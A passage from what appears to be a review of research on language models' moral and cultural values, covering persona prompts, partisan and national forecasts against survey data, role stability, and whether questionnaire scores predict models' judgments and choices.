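| Care | −5.76 / −3.67 | −5.86 / −4.94 | −7.39 / −5.31 |
| Fairness | −6.52 / −3.89 | −6.43 / −4.82 | −8.44 / −5.57 |
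| Loyalty | 1.81 / 5.36 | 1.80 / 6.64 | 1.91 / 8.34 |
| Authority | 2.90 / 6.80 | 2.84 / 7.53 | 3.64 / 9.28 |
| Purity | 0.61 / 4.83 | 0.03 / 5.31 | 1.15 / 7.09 |
| Utilitarianism | 2.35 / 1.95 | 2.81 / 2.82 | 3.50 / 4.60 |

The directions of the shifts fit the human evidence on liberals and conservatives. Their sizes are harder to interpret because they measure the distance between two extremes. A persona that rejects care disagrees that compassion for people who are suffering matters, which few real people of any party would do, so much of the shift may come from these unusual personas.

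Yuan and colleagues also surveyed 100 people, but compared only their attitudes to utilitarianism and to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. People who leaned utilitarian were 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who did not. When the models answered as themselves, their social shift was about the same size as the human difference, but their economic shift was three times as large. In the strategist's answers, both shifts were larger than the human differences. The design explains part of the excess, since the human groups only leaned one way or the other while the models endorsed or rejected everything. The study had no human comparison for the five moral foundations, which produced the largest shifts.

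A model that has just read a list of moral opinions can infer what sort of person holds them and how that person votes. The persona experiment therefore shows that models have learned how morals and politics go together in people, but not that a model's own care score determines its politics. Its results need not conflict with those of Yu and colleagues, whose care vector usually failed to make models describe themselves as more liberal.

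Asking a model to answer as someone with a given occupation also shifts its answers, even though a job title mentions no values. In the cultural map study by Eren and colleagues, answers given as police officers, judges and military officers moved from the Western cluster toward the middle of the map, and those given as pastors moved toward Latin America, while those given as rabbis and chaplains stayed near the English-speaking countries. No job brought the answers close to the African-Islamic countries. The jobs closest to each region varied by model. Those nearest Orthodox Europe were mostly in policing, prisons and law for some models, but were pipefitters and building contractors for Llama 3.3. Nobody has compared these answers with those of real pastors or pipefitters, so the study shows what the models associate with each job, not whether those associations are accurate.

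### Matching real partisans

Human data exist for political groups. In *Political Bias in LLMs*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ to 12 open models 50 times under each of four conditions (no persona, liberal, moderate and conservative), producing 2,400 completed questionnaires. The printed prompt lists options from 0 to 5 but tells the model to reply with a number from 1 to 5, which may have discouraged the strongest disagreement.

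Münker found that answers varied a lot between runs, and more with a persona than without. For the seven models with published figures, the average variance was 0.15 with no persona, 0.18 with a liberal persona, 0.24 with a conservative one and 0.37 with a moderate one. Without Qwen 72B, the moderate figure falls to 0.25, about the same as the conservative one.

A variance of 0.24 is a standard deviation of about half a point. That is a lot if the 50 runs represent one conservative answering the same question repeatedly, but too little if they represent 50 different conservatives, whose foundation scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0.

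The other finding is that the personas matched real people poorly. Münker describes this in the abstract as a weak correlation, but the paper reports average absolute differences in foundation scores and no correlations. The liberal personas differed from real liberals in a large American sample by 0.78 points on average, and the conservative personas differed from real conservatives by 0.95 points. In another American sample, real liberals and conservatives differ by only about 0.7 points, so the simulated conservatives were typically further from real conservatives than real liberals are.

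All 12 simulated conservatives were closer to American conservatives than to American liberals, and 11 of the 12 simulated liberals were closer to the liberals. Personas that answered consistently were not always accurate. Mixtral 8x7B's simulated conservative gave nearly the same answers every time (a variance of 0.04) but was 1.08 points from real conservatives. Llama 2 70B's was among the least consistent (0.51), but its average was only 0.25 points away.

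### Caricature

A persona can miss its target by exaggerating whatever makes the group distinctive. One way to measure this is to divide the gap between a model's liberal and conservative personas by the gap between real liberals and conservatives:

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{lib}} - m_{\text{con}}}{h_{\text{lib}} - h_{\text{con}}}$$

An $E$ of 1 means the difference is the right size, and a higher value means caricature. Errors that affect both personas equally do not change $E$.

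People caricature partisans too, so perfect accuracy is not the only sensible standard for a model. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) asked 2,212 Americans to complete parts of the MFQ as themselves, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. For every foundation, participants correctly judged which group scores higher but misjudged the size of the gap. The table uses their relevance ratings, and a negative gap means that conservatives score higher.

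| Foundation | Real gap | Imagined gap | $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.57 | 1.31 | 2.3 |
| Fairness | 0.67 | 1.58 | 2.4 |
| Loyalty | −0.12 | −0.59 | 4.9 |
| Authority | −0.44 | −1.05 | 2.4 |
| Purity | −0.69 | −1.32 | 1.9 |

Most of the exaggeration was about conservatives. Participants guessed that a typical conservative would rate care at 2.46, but real conservatives averaged 3.43 and even the most extreme ones averaged 3.23. Liberals, who made up over half the sample, were the least accurate about both sides, but conservatives also exaggerated the differences.

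Language models could pick up the same stereotype from their training text. Abdulhai and colleagues suspected this of GPT-3, whose conservative persona undervalued fairness as the human guessers did. Models given Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' conservative life stories overshot on authority and purity by two to three times as much as the human guessers did on similar statements (0.5 and 0.7 points). Part of that may come from the models' general tendency to agree.

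Conservative personas fit worse than liberal ones. Münker attributes this to post-training, which may make it harder for models to represent an ideology. But people also describe conservatives less accurately than liberals, so a stereotype in the training text could explain the difference by itself. Münker's distances can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether a model scored too high or too low on each foundation.

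### Keeping the role

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, tested whether simulated people stay distinct when the conversation changes. They told 21 models to play 60 characters from Tolkien's books or 50 real people. Each model, in character, first exchanged a few messages with a copy of itself that played a human user. They discussed one of the five topics from the earlier GPT-3.5 experiments, such as chess or a poem. The model then answered the PVQ-40.

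The main measure was rank-order stability. For each value, the team ranked the characters from highest to lowest after one topic and again after another, then correlated the two rankings. If Gandalf is more benevolent than Saruman after a chat about chess, he should still be more benevolent after a poem. This doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that always made Gandalf greedy for power would score perfectly.

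The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a stability of 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Stability was 0.57 for human children measured at ages 10 and 12, and 0.66 for young adults measured at 20 and 28. The model was less stable than both human groups, even though years of growing up should change a person more than a few messages about grammar change a well-known character.

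Mixtral's stability for the fictional characters fell as conversations grew longer, from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 35, then leveled off. Yet each character's own ordering of the ten values stayed about as stable across topics as before. Both results would follow if all the characters drifted toward the same profile. Gandalf and Saruman would each keep steady priorities, but those priorities would be nearly identical, so small chance differences would decide which of them scored higher. Kovač and colleagues confirmed this drift and suspect that training models to be helpful assistants causes it.

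Some newer models do much better. On the Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the same research group, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B all have a stability of about 0.81. The leaderboard's test differs from the earlier one, with new characters, longer and more varied conversations, and a different topic for each character. It appears to be harder, since Mixtral scores only 0.28 on it, so the improvement is probably real. Other newer models score lower, with Llama 4 Scout at 0.50 and Microsoft's phi-4 at 0.10. High stability also doesn't guarantee a good fit to Schwartz's theory, since even the best models' answers fit it less well than psychologists normally require of human data.

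### No fixed values, or a good actor

Some researchers take the ease of steering a model as a sign that it has no values of its own. Yuan and colleagues, for example, conclude that political behavior in models emerges from the moral cues and the role in the prompt rather than being a fixed trait. Others could reply that the model is only following instructions and may still have its own values, just as an actor who plays a tyrant keeps their own opinions.

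Steering alone isn't enough to decide between these views, because people can be steered in the same sense. Participants in the stereotype study gave very different answers as themselves and as a typical conservative, and nobody took this as evidence that they had no morals. Costa and colleagues also found that the easily steered models were not the erratic ones. Unrequested changes in a model's answers are better evidence against fixed values. For example, GPT-3.5 ranked values differently in a chat message and in computer code.

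Some results also suggest that models keep default leanings of their own when given a role. The models in the occupation study stayed mostly in the Western part of the map whatever job they were assigned. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, when a model answered as itself rather than predicting someone else's answers, moral personas usually had less effect on the social axis, and the model's stated reasons usually followed the assigned value less closely. Mixtral's characters became more alike as the conversation went on.

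The comparison with an actor is imperfect because an actor has a life offstage, while a model's default answers come from another role, the helpful assistant, which post-training has taught it to play. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that a role changes more than the final answer. With a liberal persona, words the model associated with "liberal" were also closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75), and with a conservative persona the association reversed (0.79). A good actor might learn to think this way too, so the result doesn't rule out a separate set of values, but it makes it harder to treat the default profile as the model's real values and every other profile as a performance.

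The default profile could instead be the role the model has been trained in most and returns to when the prompt's influence fades. That would explain the easy steering and the drift. A direct test would give a model a persona, hold a long conversation with it about other topics, and then compare its scores with its default profile as well as with the other characters' scores.

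## Answering for a country

A persona prompt can also give a model a nationality. A user may instead mention living in Jordan while asking about something else, or ask how Jordanians would answer. James Wedgwood and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared these country cues in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 language-country pairs, such as Arabic with Jordan and English with Kenya.

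Each question came in four versions, all in the language of the pair:

- language only, with no country
- user's country: "I am from Jordan."
- persona: "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- forecast: "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

### Shift and directional alignment

A country cue can change a model's answer without bringing it any closer to the people of that country, so the team measured the two effects separately. If $B$ is the model's default answer in English, $R$ is its answer to one of the other prompts and $H$ is the distribution of human answers, then

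$$\text{shift} = d(R,B), \qquad \text{directional alignment} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

where $d$ is a distance from 0 to 1. For ordered options, the distance between one answer and a population is the average number of steps between that answer and people's answers, divided by the largest number of steps possible. For unordered options, it is the share of people who chose something else.

Suppose 60% of a country's people call religion very important in their lives, 25% rather important, 10% not very important and 5% not at all important. The model's default answer is "not very important", so its distance from the population is $(0.60 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 1)/3 = 0.50$. The table shows how this distance changes if a country cue changes the answer.

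| New answer | Distance from population | Shift | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very important | 0.20 | 0.67 | +0.30 |
| Rather important | 0.27 | 0.33 | +0.23 |
| Not at all important | 0.80 | 0.33 | −0.30 |

The last two answers are equally far from the default, but only one is an improvement. Even the best answer is 0.20 from the population, because a single answer can't match people who disagree.

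The next table gives the averages from the experiment, with the shift first in each cell and the directional alignment second.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language only | 0.137 / −0.005 | 0.105 / −0.010 | 0.128 / +0.012 | 0.128 / −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.166 / +0.007 | 0.150 / +0.018 | 0.168 / +0.038 | 0.169 / −0.007 |
| Persona | 0.193 / +0.031 | 0.192 / +0.019 | 0.216 / +0.059 | 0.216 / +0.020 |
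| Forecast | 0.261 / +0.073 | 0.209 / +0.019 | 0.238 / +0.075 | 0.255 / +0.034 |

Forecast prompts worked best for every model except Claude, which did about equally well with all three country cues. With a forecast prompt, GPT-5.4's average distance from the population fell from 0.343 to 0.270. Directional alignment can't be larger than the shift, so dividing it by the shift gives the share of a model's movement that was improvement, which was about 28% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude. Part of the remaining distance of 0.270 is unavoidable, as in the example, but it is unclear how much.

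Two details make the models harder to compare. Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecast questions, against 97% for GPT-5.4, mainly because it refused many of them in Arabic. If it refused the ones it would have got wrong, its score is too high. Every prompt also ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. This instruction contradicts the question in a forecast prompt, so the models might have made better forecasts without it.

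The models improved most on religion, but they also improved on other topics. GPT-5.4's forecasts had a directional alignment of 0.187 on questions about religion and science, compared with 0.111 on economic questions. The models also did well on the choice between freedom and security and on worries about war. They did badly on trust in institutions, fair elections, corruption and what is essential to democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high institutional trust in China and overestimated trust in India.

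The gains were largest for countries where people's answers differ most from the models' default answers, such as Jordan, Egypt and India. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained 0.025 at most, and Qwen's forecasts were further from the population's answers than its defaults were. When a model's default answers are already close to a population's, there is little room for improvement, and a model that adjusts them can easily overshoot.

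Models built for a particular language had no advantage. For the three Arabic-speaking countries, forecasts by Jais, an Arabic model, had an average directional alignment of −0.022, while the four general models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais is much smaller than the general models, so this is weak evidence about the value of Arabic training text.

### Forecasting the cultural map

Daryani and colleagues also used forecasts, which became much more accurate when the country was named. The four models' average distance from the 40 countries' positions on the cultural map fell from 0.49–0.62 units to 0.15–0.24. Placing every country at the center of the map would give an average distance of 0.40.

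Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A shortage of text can't easily explain this, because Japanese and Korean text is plentiful online.

The team then looked at change over time by finding which survey wave was closest to each forecast and asking the models about the years of earlier waves.

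| Model | Average distance, country named | Average lag behind latest survey | Share of real change captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 4.5 years | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 years | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 6.0 years | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 4.7 years | 68% |

The lag is less certain than it looks. A model's answers can't match a wave later than the latest one, so random errors can make a model look out of date but never ahead. The direction of the errors also only partly fits a lag. Nearly all the countries have moved toward secular and self-expression values, so an outdated forecast should be too low on both axes. Three of the four models did place countries slightly too close to the traditional end, but three also placed them too far toward self-expression.

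The evidence that models understate change is stronger. The last column of the table covers the ten countries that moved steadily in one direction, such as Germany, Brazil and Turkey. If one of them moved 0.30 units between its first and last surveys, Claude would typically forecast a move of about 0.14. All four models also overstated change in the four most stable countries. The forecasts seem to capture the general trend toward more secular and self-expressive societies much better than they capture which countries changed and when.

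Reversals were especially hard to forecast. Six countries, including India, Japan and Jordan, reversed direction during the period. Across the four models, the forecasts showed a sharp turn with at least half the real movement in only four of 24 cases. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly changed the accuracy of the forecasts for the present.

### Forecasting moral values in 48 countries

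Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) reached a much harsher verdict in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a study of moral foundations published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They asked OpenAI's models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. They asked each question ten times and compared the forecasts with the answers of 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*.

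The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Their forecasts were too high on care and authority for Western countries, and too low on equality and purity for most countries. The total error for each country, measured as the straight-line distance between the six forecast scores and the six real ones, was largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Models from Meta and Google gave similar results.

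Two further studies checked whether the result depended on the language or the questionnaire. In the first, 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language answered in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and the models made their forecasts in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The second study used Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven cooperative strategies, including family loyalty, reciprocity and bravery. The same pattern appeared across 63 countries.

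Zewail and colleagues interpret the errors as stereotyping, in which a model attributes more virtue to familiar groups than to unfamiliar ones. A model that underestimates the differences between countries would make similar errors. For example, if the average rating is 4.0 in one country and 3.4 in another, a model that moves every forecast halfway toward 3.5 will predict 3.75 for the first, 0.25 too low, and 3.45 for the second, 0.05 too high. If ratings are generally higher outside the West, these errors match the published pattern, including the larger errors for non-Western countries. The model would still have a Western bias, because 3.5 is closer to the second country's average, but it could make these errors without attributing less virtue to unfamiliar groups.

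People in different countries also use rating scales differently, and MFQ-2 scoring doesn't correct for this. A forecast that is too low on all six foundations may therefore underestimate how high people tend to rate things in general, rather than how much they care about morality. Another ratings questionnaire can't rule this out, because people would bring the same habits to it. Centring the human and forecast scores would show how much of the error remains.

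When a model answers as someone from a particular country, the overall level of its ratings can strongly affect how well it matches people there. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had six open models answer the MFQ-2 as each of 19 nationalities, 50 times per nationality. Japan was the worst match for five of the models but the best match for Mistral 7B. Japanese people's ratings are unusually low, so probably Mistral 7B gave low ratings whatever nationality it was assigned and the other models gave ratings that were too high for Japan. If so, a good match with a country is weak evidence that a model understands that country's moral priorities.

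Münker concludes that the models make different cultures look alike, but the paper's significance tests only partly support this. In three of the six models, answers differed significantly between nationalities on at least 32 of the 36 items, and only Mistral 7B showed no significant difference on most items. The tests can show that the nationality affects the answers, but not that the differences are large enough or in the right direction. The size of the errors is also unclear, because the paper calls them average differences but some exceed 4, the largest difference possible on a scale from 1 to 5. They are probably sums over the six foundations.

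### Countries too similar, compatriots even more so

The best evidence that models underestimate differences between countries comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). The study used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviors, such as laughing or flirting, in ten situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations of behavior and situation.

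The researchers measured the size of the differences between societies separately from their pattern. For the size, they divided the standard deviation of a model's forecasts across societies by the standard deviation of the real averages. For the pattern, they correlated the forecasts with the averages. A model that put every society in the right order but halved all the differences would score 0.5 on the first measure and 1 on the second. The four models scored 0.43 to 0.49 on the first and only 0.23 to 0.33 on the second, so they understated the differences and often got the order wrong.

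The models' forecasts were better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this is because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behavior. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Asking in local languages helped modestly. But no model reproduced the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, although people in both countries had taken the same Arabic survey.

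*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to report the opposite. On WVS questions, a simulated person's country explained more of the variation in answers than a real person's country does. This held for nearly all combinations of question and country for two Claude models and the larger of the Llama models tested. The paper calls the simulated population a caricature of the real one rather than a blurred copy.

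Both results can be true of the same model. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between countries' averages and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation among people within a country, the share of the variation that country explains is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Suppose that among real people the standard deviation is 0.5 between countries ($\sigma_b$) and 1.5 within them ($\sigma_w$), so country explains 10% of the variance. If a model reduces both to 0.25, country explains 50% of the variance in its answers, even though its countries are too similar to one another. The share rises because the model halves the differences between countries but shrinks the differences among people in the same country, such as Egyptians, by a factor of six.

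Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, presents evidence that models make little use of details about individuals. Wang gave two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions of real respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries and compared the models' answers to 42 questions with the respondents' own. When the description contained only gender, age and year of birth, the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement, and the models could hardly predict individual answers.

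Wang also made a forecast without a language model, by averaging the real answers from neighboring countries. This forecast was more accurate than every version of the simulation and ranked the countries about as well. It is much harder to match than a forecast that places every country at the center of a map, and it might be hard for larger models to match too.

### Personas built from survey answers

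If a nationality gives a model too little information about individuals, researchers can describe those individuals' values instead. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) did this for ten countries, nine of them at the outer edge of the cultural map. They turned real respondents' answers to the map's questions into short descriptions, one per answer, and asked 12 models to answer 35 other WVS questions as each respondent. They then averaged the results for each country.

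For most combinations of model and country, these personas reproduced national averages better than a country's name or demographic details did. The largest gains were for countries that are probably rare in training text, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to a description of someone's values made only a modest difference, which suggests that a country's name mainly helps a model infer values missing from the prompt. The method needs a real survey of the country first, so it can extend a survey to new questions but not replace it.

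The simulated answers were still less varied than people's. Raising the temperature spreads them out, but it usually changes their average too. Abels and colleagues therefore corrected each option's probability $p_k$ as follows:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the option's number, $T$ is the temperature and $\beta$ is the value that keeps the average the same. An invented example with a temperature of 3 shows the effect.

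| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 8% | 85% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.45 |
| Temperature only | 13% | 21% | 47% | 18% | 2.70 | 0.92 |
| With correction | 8% | 17% | 49% | 26% | 2.93 | 0.86 |

The corrected answers matched the spread of human answers much better. But the researchers chose the temperature by fitting it to human answers on the other questions, so the result doesn't show that the models alone could predict how much people disagree.

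Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, built personas without using real respondents. They took ten attributes from the WVS, such as religiosity, national pride and trust, and had a model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. When a model answered WVS questions as these personas, its answers matched those of human groups from the same continent, type of settlement and level of education with a score of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. That score may be less impressive than it sounds, because if the researchers scaled their distances from 0 to 1, choosing all four options equally often would score 0.70 against the invented population in the religion example.

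Greco and colleagues also gave the personas the MFQ-2. Scores for loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with the cultural attributes, while care and equality hardly changed. They point out that this fits the distinction between individualizing and binding foundations. The choice of attributes also partly explains the pattern. National pride nearly duplicates the loyalty items about one's country, and religiosity is closely related to purity, but none of the ten attributes has much to do with compassion.

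### Why the verdicts differ

These studies describe models' portrayals of countries as anything from broadly accurate to stereotyped. Much of the disagreement comes from what each team asked the models for and how it counted errors.

| Study | Forecast | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daryani and colleagues | Distributions for the map's ten indicators | Distance on two axes | Average error of 0.15 to 0.24, against 0.40 for guessing the center |
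| Wedgwood and colleagues | One answer to each of 101 WVS questions | Distance from human answers, question by question | 0.27 to 0.29, against 0.31 to 0.37 for default answers |
| Zewail and colleagues | Average ratings on the MFQ-2 | Difference from uncentred human scores | Too high in the West and too low elsewhere |
| Eriksson and colleagues | Average ratings of 150 everyday norms | Size and order of differences, norm by norm | Under half the real size, often in the wrong order |

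The map is the easiest test. Each axis averages five indicators, so errors on single questions partly cancel out. If the errors were independent and equally large, the error on an axis would be about 45% of the error on one indicator. The map also relies on questions about God, abortion and homosexuality, where differences between countries are large and well known. It has no questions about trust in courts or fair elections, which the models in Wedgwood's study did poorly on. Abels and colleagues add that because the map is so well studied, models may recover its patterns more easily than less documented ones.

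Differences in model age explain less of the disagreement. Zewail and colleagues' main results come from OpenAI models up to GPT-4o, while Daryani and colleagues tested much more recent ones, so some of the errors in moral forecasts may have shrunk. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 still greatly underestimated how much societies differ in everyday norms. On the cultural map, however, the spread between countries was significantly too small in only three of the eight combinations of model and axis. Current models seem to predict large, familiar differences between countries fairly well but small, specific ones poorly.

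Even a perfect forecast would show that a model has accurate information about a country's values, not that it holds them. The same model makes forecasts for Iran and the Netherlands, and it can't hold both countries' values. A bad forecast for Nigeria also doesn't show that a model's own values are Western, since the model may have too little information about Nigerians. Answers to persona prompts are harder to interpret than forecasts, because they may mix the model's information about a country with its default leanings.

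When no society is named, the models' ratings of everyday norms are closer to their forecasts for Americans than to Americans' actual ratings. Eriksson and colleagues had the models rate the 150 norms this way and compared the results with the models' forecasts and with real people's ratings. For three of the four models, the default ratings were closest to the model's own forecast for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. In the comparison with real people, the United States was only between the 4th and the 24th closest of the 90 societies.

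## Whether the scores predict what models say and do

A high score for care or a low score for power matters little to someone who plans to use a model as an adviser unless it predicts other behavior, such as how the model judges a particular case, what advice it gives users, or what it chooses in a task. Psychologists call this predictive validity. Without it, a score describes only the model's answers to the questionnaire.

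Economists have a similar problem when they ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner lake. Where possible, they check the answers against real payments. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies the economists' tests to language models and argues that this check has no direct equivalent there, because models have nothing at stake. Researchers can still compare a model's scores with its judgments, advice and choices.

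Researchers first have to decide which differences the scores should predict. A questionnaire for people works if, for example, people who score higher on power act differently from those who score lower. Studies of models have compared repeated runs of one model, different models, one model in several roles, or the different values in one model's profile. These comparisons can give different results.

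| | Care score | Advice favoring care | Power score | Advice favoring power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.5 | 50% | 2.0 | 10% |
| Model B | 5.0 | 55% | 2.5 | 5% |

The scores correctly predict that each model's advice will favor care more often than power. But they predict the wrong order for the two models on power, since Model B has the higher power score and its advice favors power less often than Model A's.

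### Abstract principles and concrete cases

For *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the MFQ and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes in the same conversation. The questionnaire came first in half of the 200 runs per model. The team treated each run as one respondent and kept 189 valid runs for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude.

Nunes and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings of each group of vignettes from the five MFQ scores. In people, the scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation, and a person's score on each foundation helps predict how wrong they find violations of it. In the models, the scores explained at most about 10%. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of violation, while in GPT-4 loyalty was the only foundation whose score clearly predicted ratings of the vignettes about it. They call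 this hypocrisy, meaning a conflict between the principles a model endorses and its judgments of cases.

A model whose judgments always matched its principles could also fail this test. If it called fairness extremely relevant and cheating extremely wrong in every run, neither answer would vary, so one couldn't explain variation in the other. As with the repeated runs in the tests of Schwartz's circle, all the runs of GPT-4 came from a single respondent. They differed because of random sampling, the order of the two instruments and the shuffled items, not because of different moral convictions. The result shows only that a slightly higher care score in a run doesn't predict harsher judgments of cruelty in that run, not that GPT-4 is hypocritical.

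### Choices in everyday dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the PVQ-40 with choices in situations that people had described on Reddit. The team selected 3,000 posts about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. For each post, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote one possible action for each of Schwartz's ten values, and the team arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions.

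In one post, a separated parent is upset that their son's father will take the boy to his new partner's house without discussing it first. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify what they agreed, focus on how much the boy will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the father of their family traditions.

Ten models took both tests, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. So did 47 Americans, who each answered a little over 100 of the questions. For the PVQ, the team centred the scores. For the dilemmas, they calculated how often a respondent chose each value and subtracted the 10% expected from random choice. The two profiles correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

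Huang and colleagues conclude that models and people share a gap between the values they state and those they act on. But they appear to have correlated average profiles, which contain only ten values. If so, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.32 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is too wide to show whether models act on their stated values less than people do, or even whether the true correlation is above zero. Average profiles also can't show whether people who value power more also choose it more often.

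The options may explain part of the mismatch. On the dilemmas, the models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average, and every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above. Individual people disagreed with one another far more. If the actions written to express power or tradition are often bad advice, most respondents will avoid them whatever their values. Because the models chose almost identically, there were also almost no differences between them for a questionnaire to predict.

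When the team told four models which value to look for, the models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time, so the problem is not that they don't know the values. They did slightly worse when told to act as a person who holds that value. Gemini had the largest drop, averaging 3.9%.

Models' choices were at least steadier than their self-descriptions. In Huang's study, rewording the prompt changed the PVQ scores by 9.3% on average and the dilemma scores by 2.5%. Part of this difference arises because the dilemma scores average over thousands of dilemmas, while the PVQ-40 has only a few items per value. *GYROval* lists another dilemma study with a similar result. Across five contexts, the agreement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's priorities was 0.76 when the researchers inferred them from its choices and 0.55 when the model stated them, where 1 is perfect agreement. For GPT-4o, the figures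 were 0.69 and 0.63.

### Responses that people with a given value prefer

An action can seem to express a value without appealing to the people who hold it. Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, checked this for two earlier collections of texts labelled with values. They asked people how similar each text was to their own thoughts, then compared the ratings with the same people's questionnaire scores. The original labels matched these results for only 5% of the texts in one collection and 10% in the other. Huang's dilemmas may have the same weakness. Experts matched 91% of the actions they checked to the intended values, but this does not show that people who hold those values would choose those actions.

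Han and colleagues therefore based the labels on human ratings. They took 104 real questions from chatbot logs, Reddit and an advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five responses to each. Then 681 people completed a 21-item version of the PVQ and rated how similar some of the 520 responses were to their own thoughts. Each response had about 46 raters. A response counted as a measure of a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or higher with the raters' scores on that value.

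This links the labels to people's values, but some of the labels are probably due to chance. Comparing 520 responses with ten values produces 5,200 correlations. With 46 raters, about 4% of these, or roughly 220, would be above 0.3 or below -0.3 by chance even if the responses were unrelated to the values. Han and colleagues found 549, so chance could explain up to two fifths of them.

When 44 models rated the responses, most of them favored benevolence, security and self-direction over tradition, power and achievement. These ratings are still self-reports, because the prompt asked each model how similar a response was to its own thoughts.

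Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, used the same responses in a test closer to behavior. They gave eight open models the original questions and calculated how likely each model was to write each response. They scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the responses that measure it, then compared each model's resulting ranking of the ten values with its rankings on two versions of the PVQ.

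The two PVQ rankings agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The ranking from response probabilities had a correlation of only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the 21-item version. The correlation with the PVQ-40 varied widely between models, from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B. Items for the same value also got similar scores only on the questionnaire. The value an item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's PVQ-40 ratings, against 23% expected by chance, but about 4% of the variation in response probabilities, which is what chance would produce.

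Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the stable dispositions suggested by questionnaires may not exist. But their measure of behavior nearly always gives long responses a lower probability than short ones, because each extra word multiplies in another probability below 1 and the published formula does not correct for length. The accidental labels also add noise. Even a correct label may mean a correlation of only 0.3, so responses that measure the same value may have little in common. People's ratings of these responses would show how much agreement to expect.

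The study's persona experiment is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, a left-wing or right-wing person, and compared the resulting shifts with differences between such people in the European Social Survey. A score of 1 means the two patterns match, and −1 means they are opposite. The PVQ-40 answers scored 0.86 for the left-wing persona and 0.69 for the right-wing one, while the response probabilities scored 0.65 and −0.68.

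Left-wing and right-wing people differ from the average in roughly opposite directions, so scores of 0.65 and −0.68 suggest that both personas shifted the probabilities in much the same direction. Perhaps any persona prompt makes certain kinds of response more likely. Male and female personas produced the same pattern. A model given a persona may answer a values questionnaire convincingly but not give advice that reflects those values.

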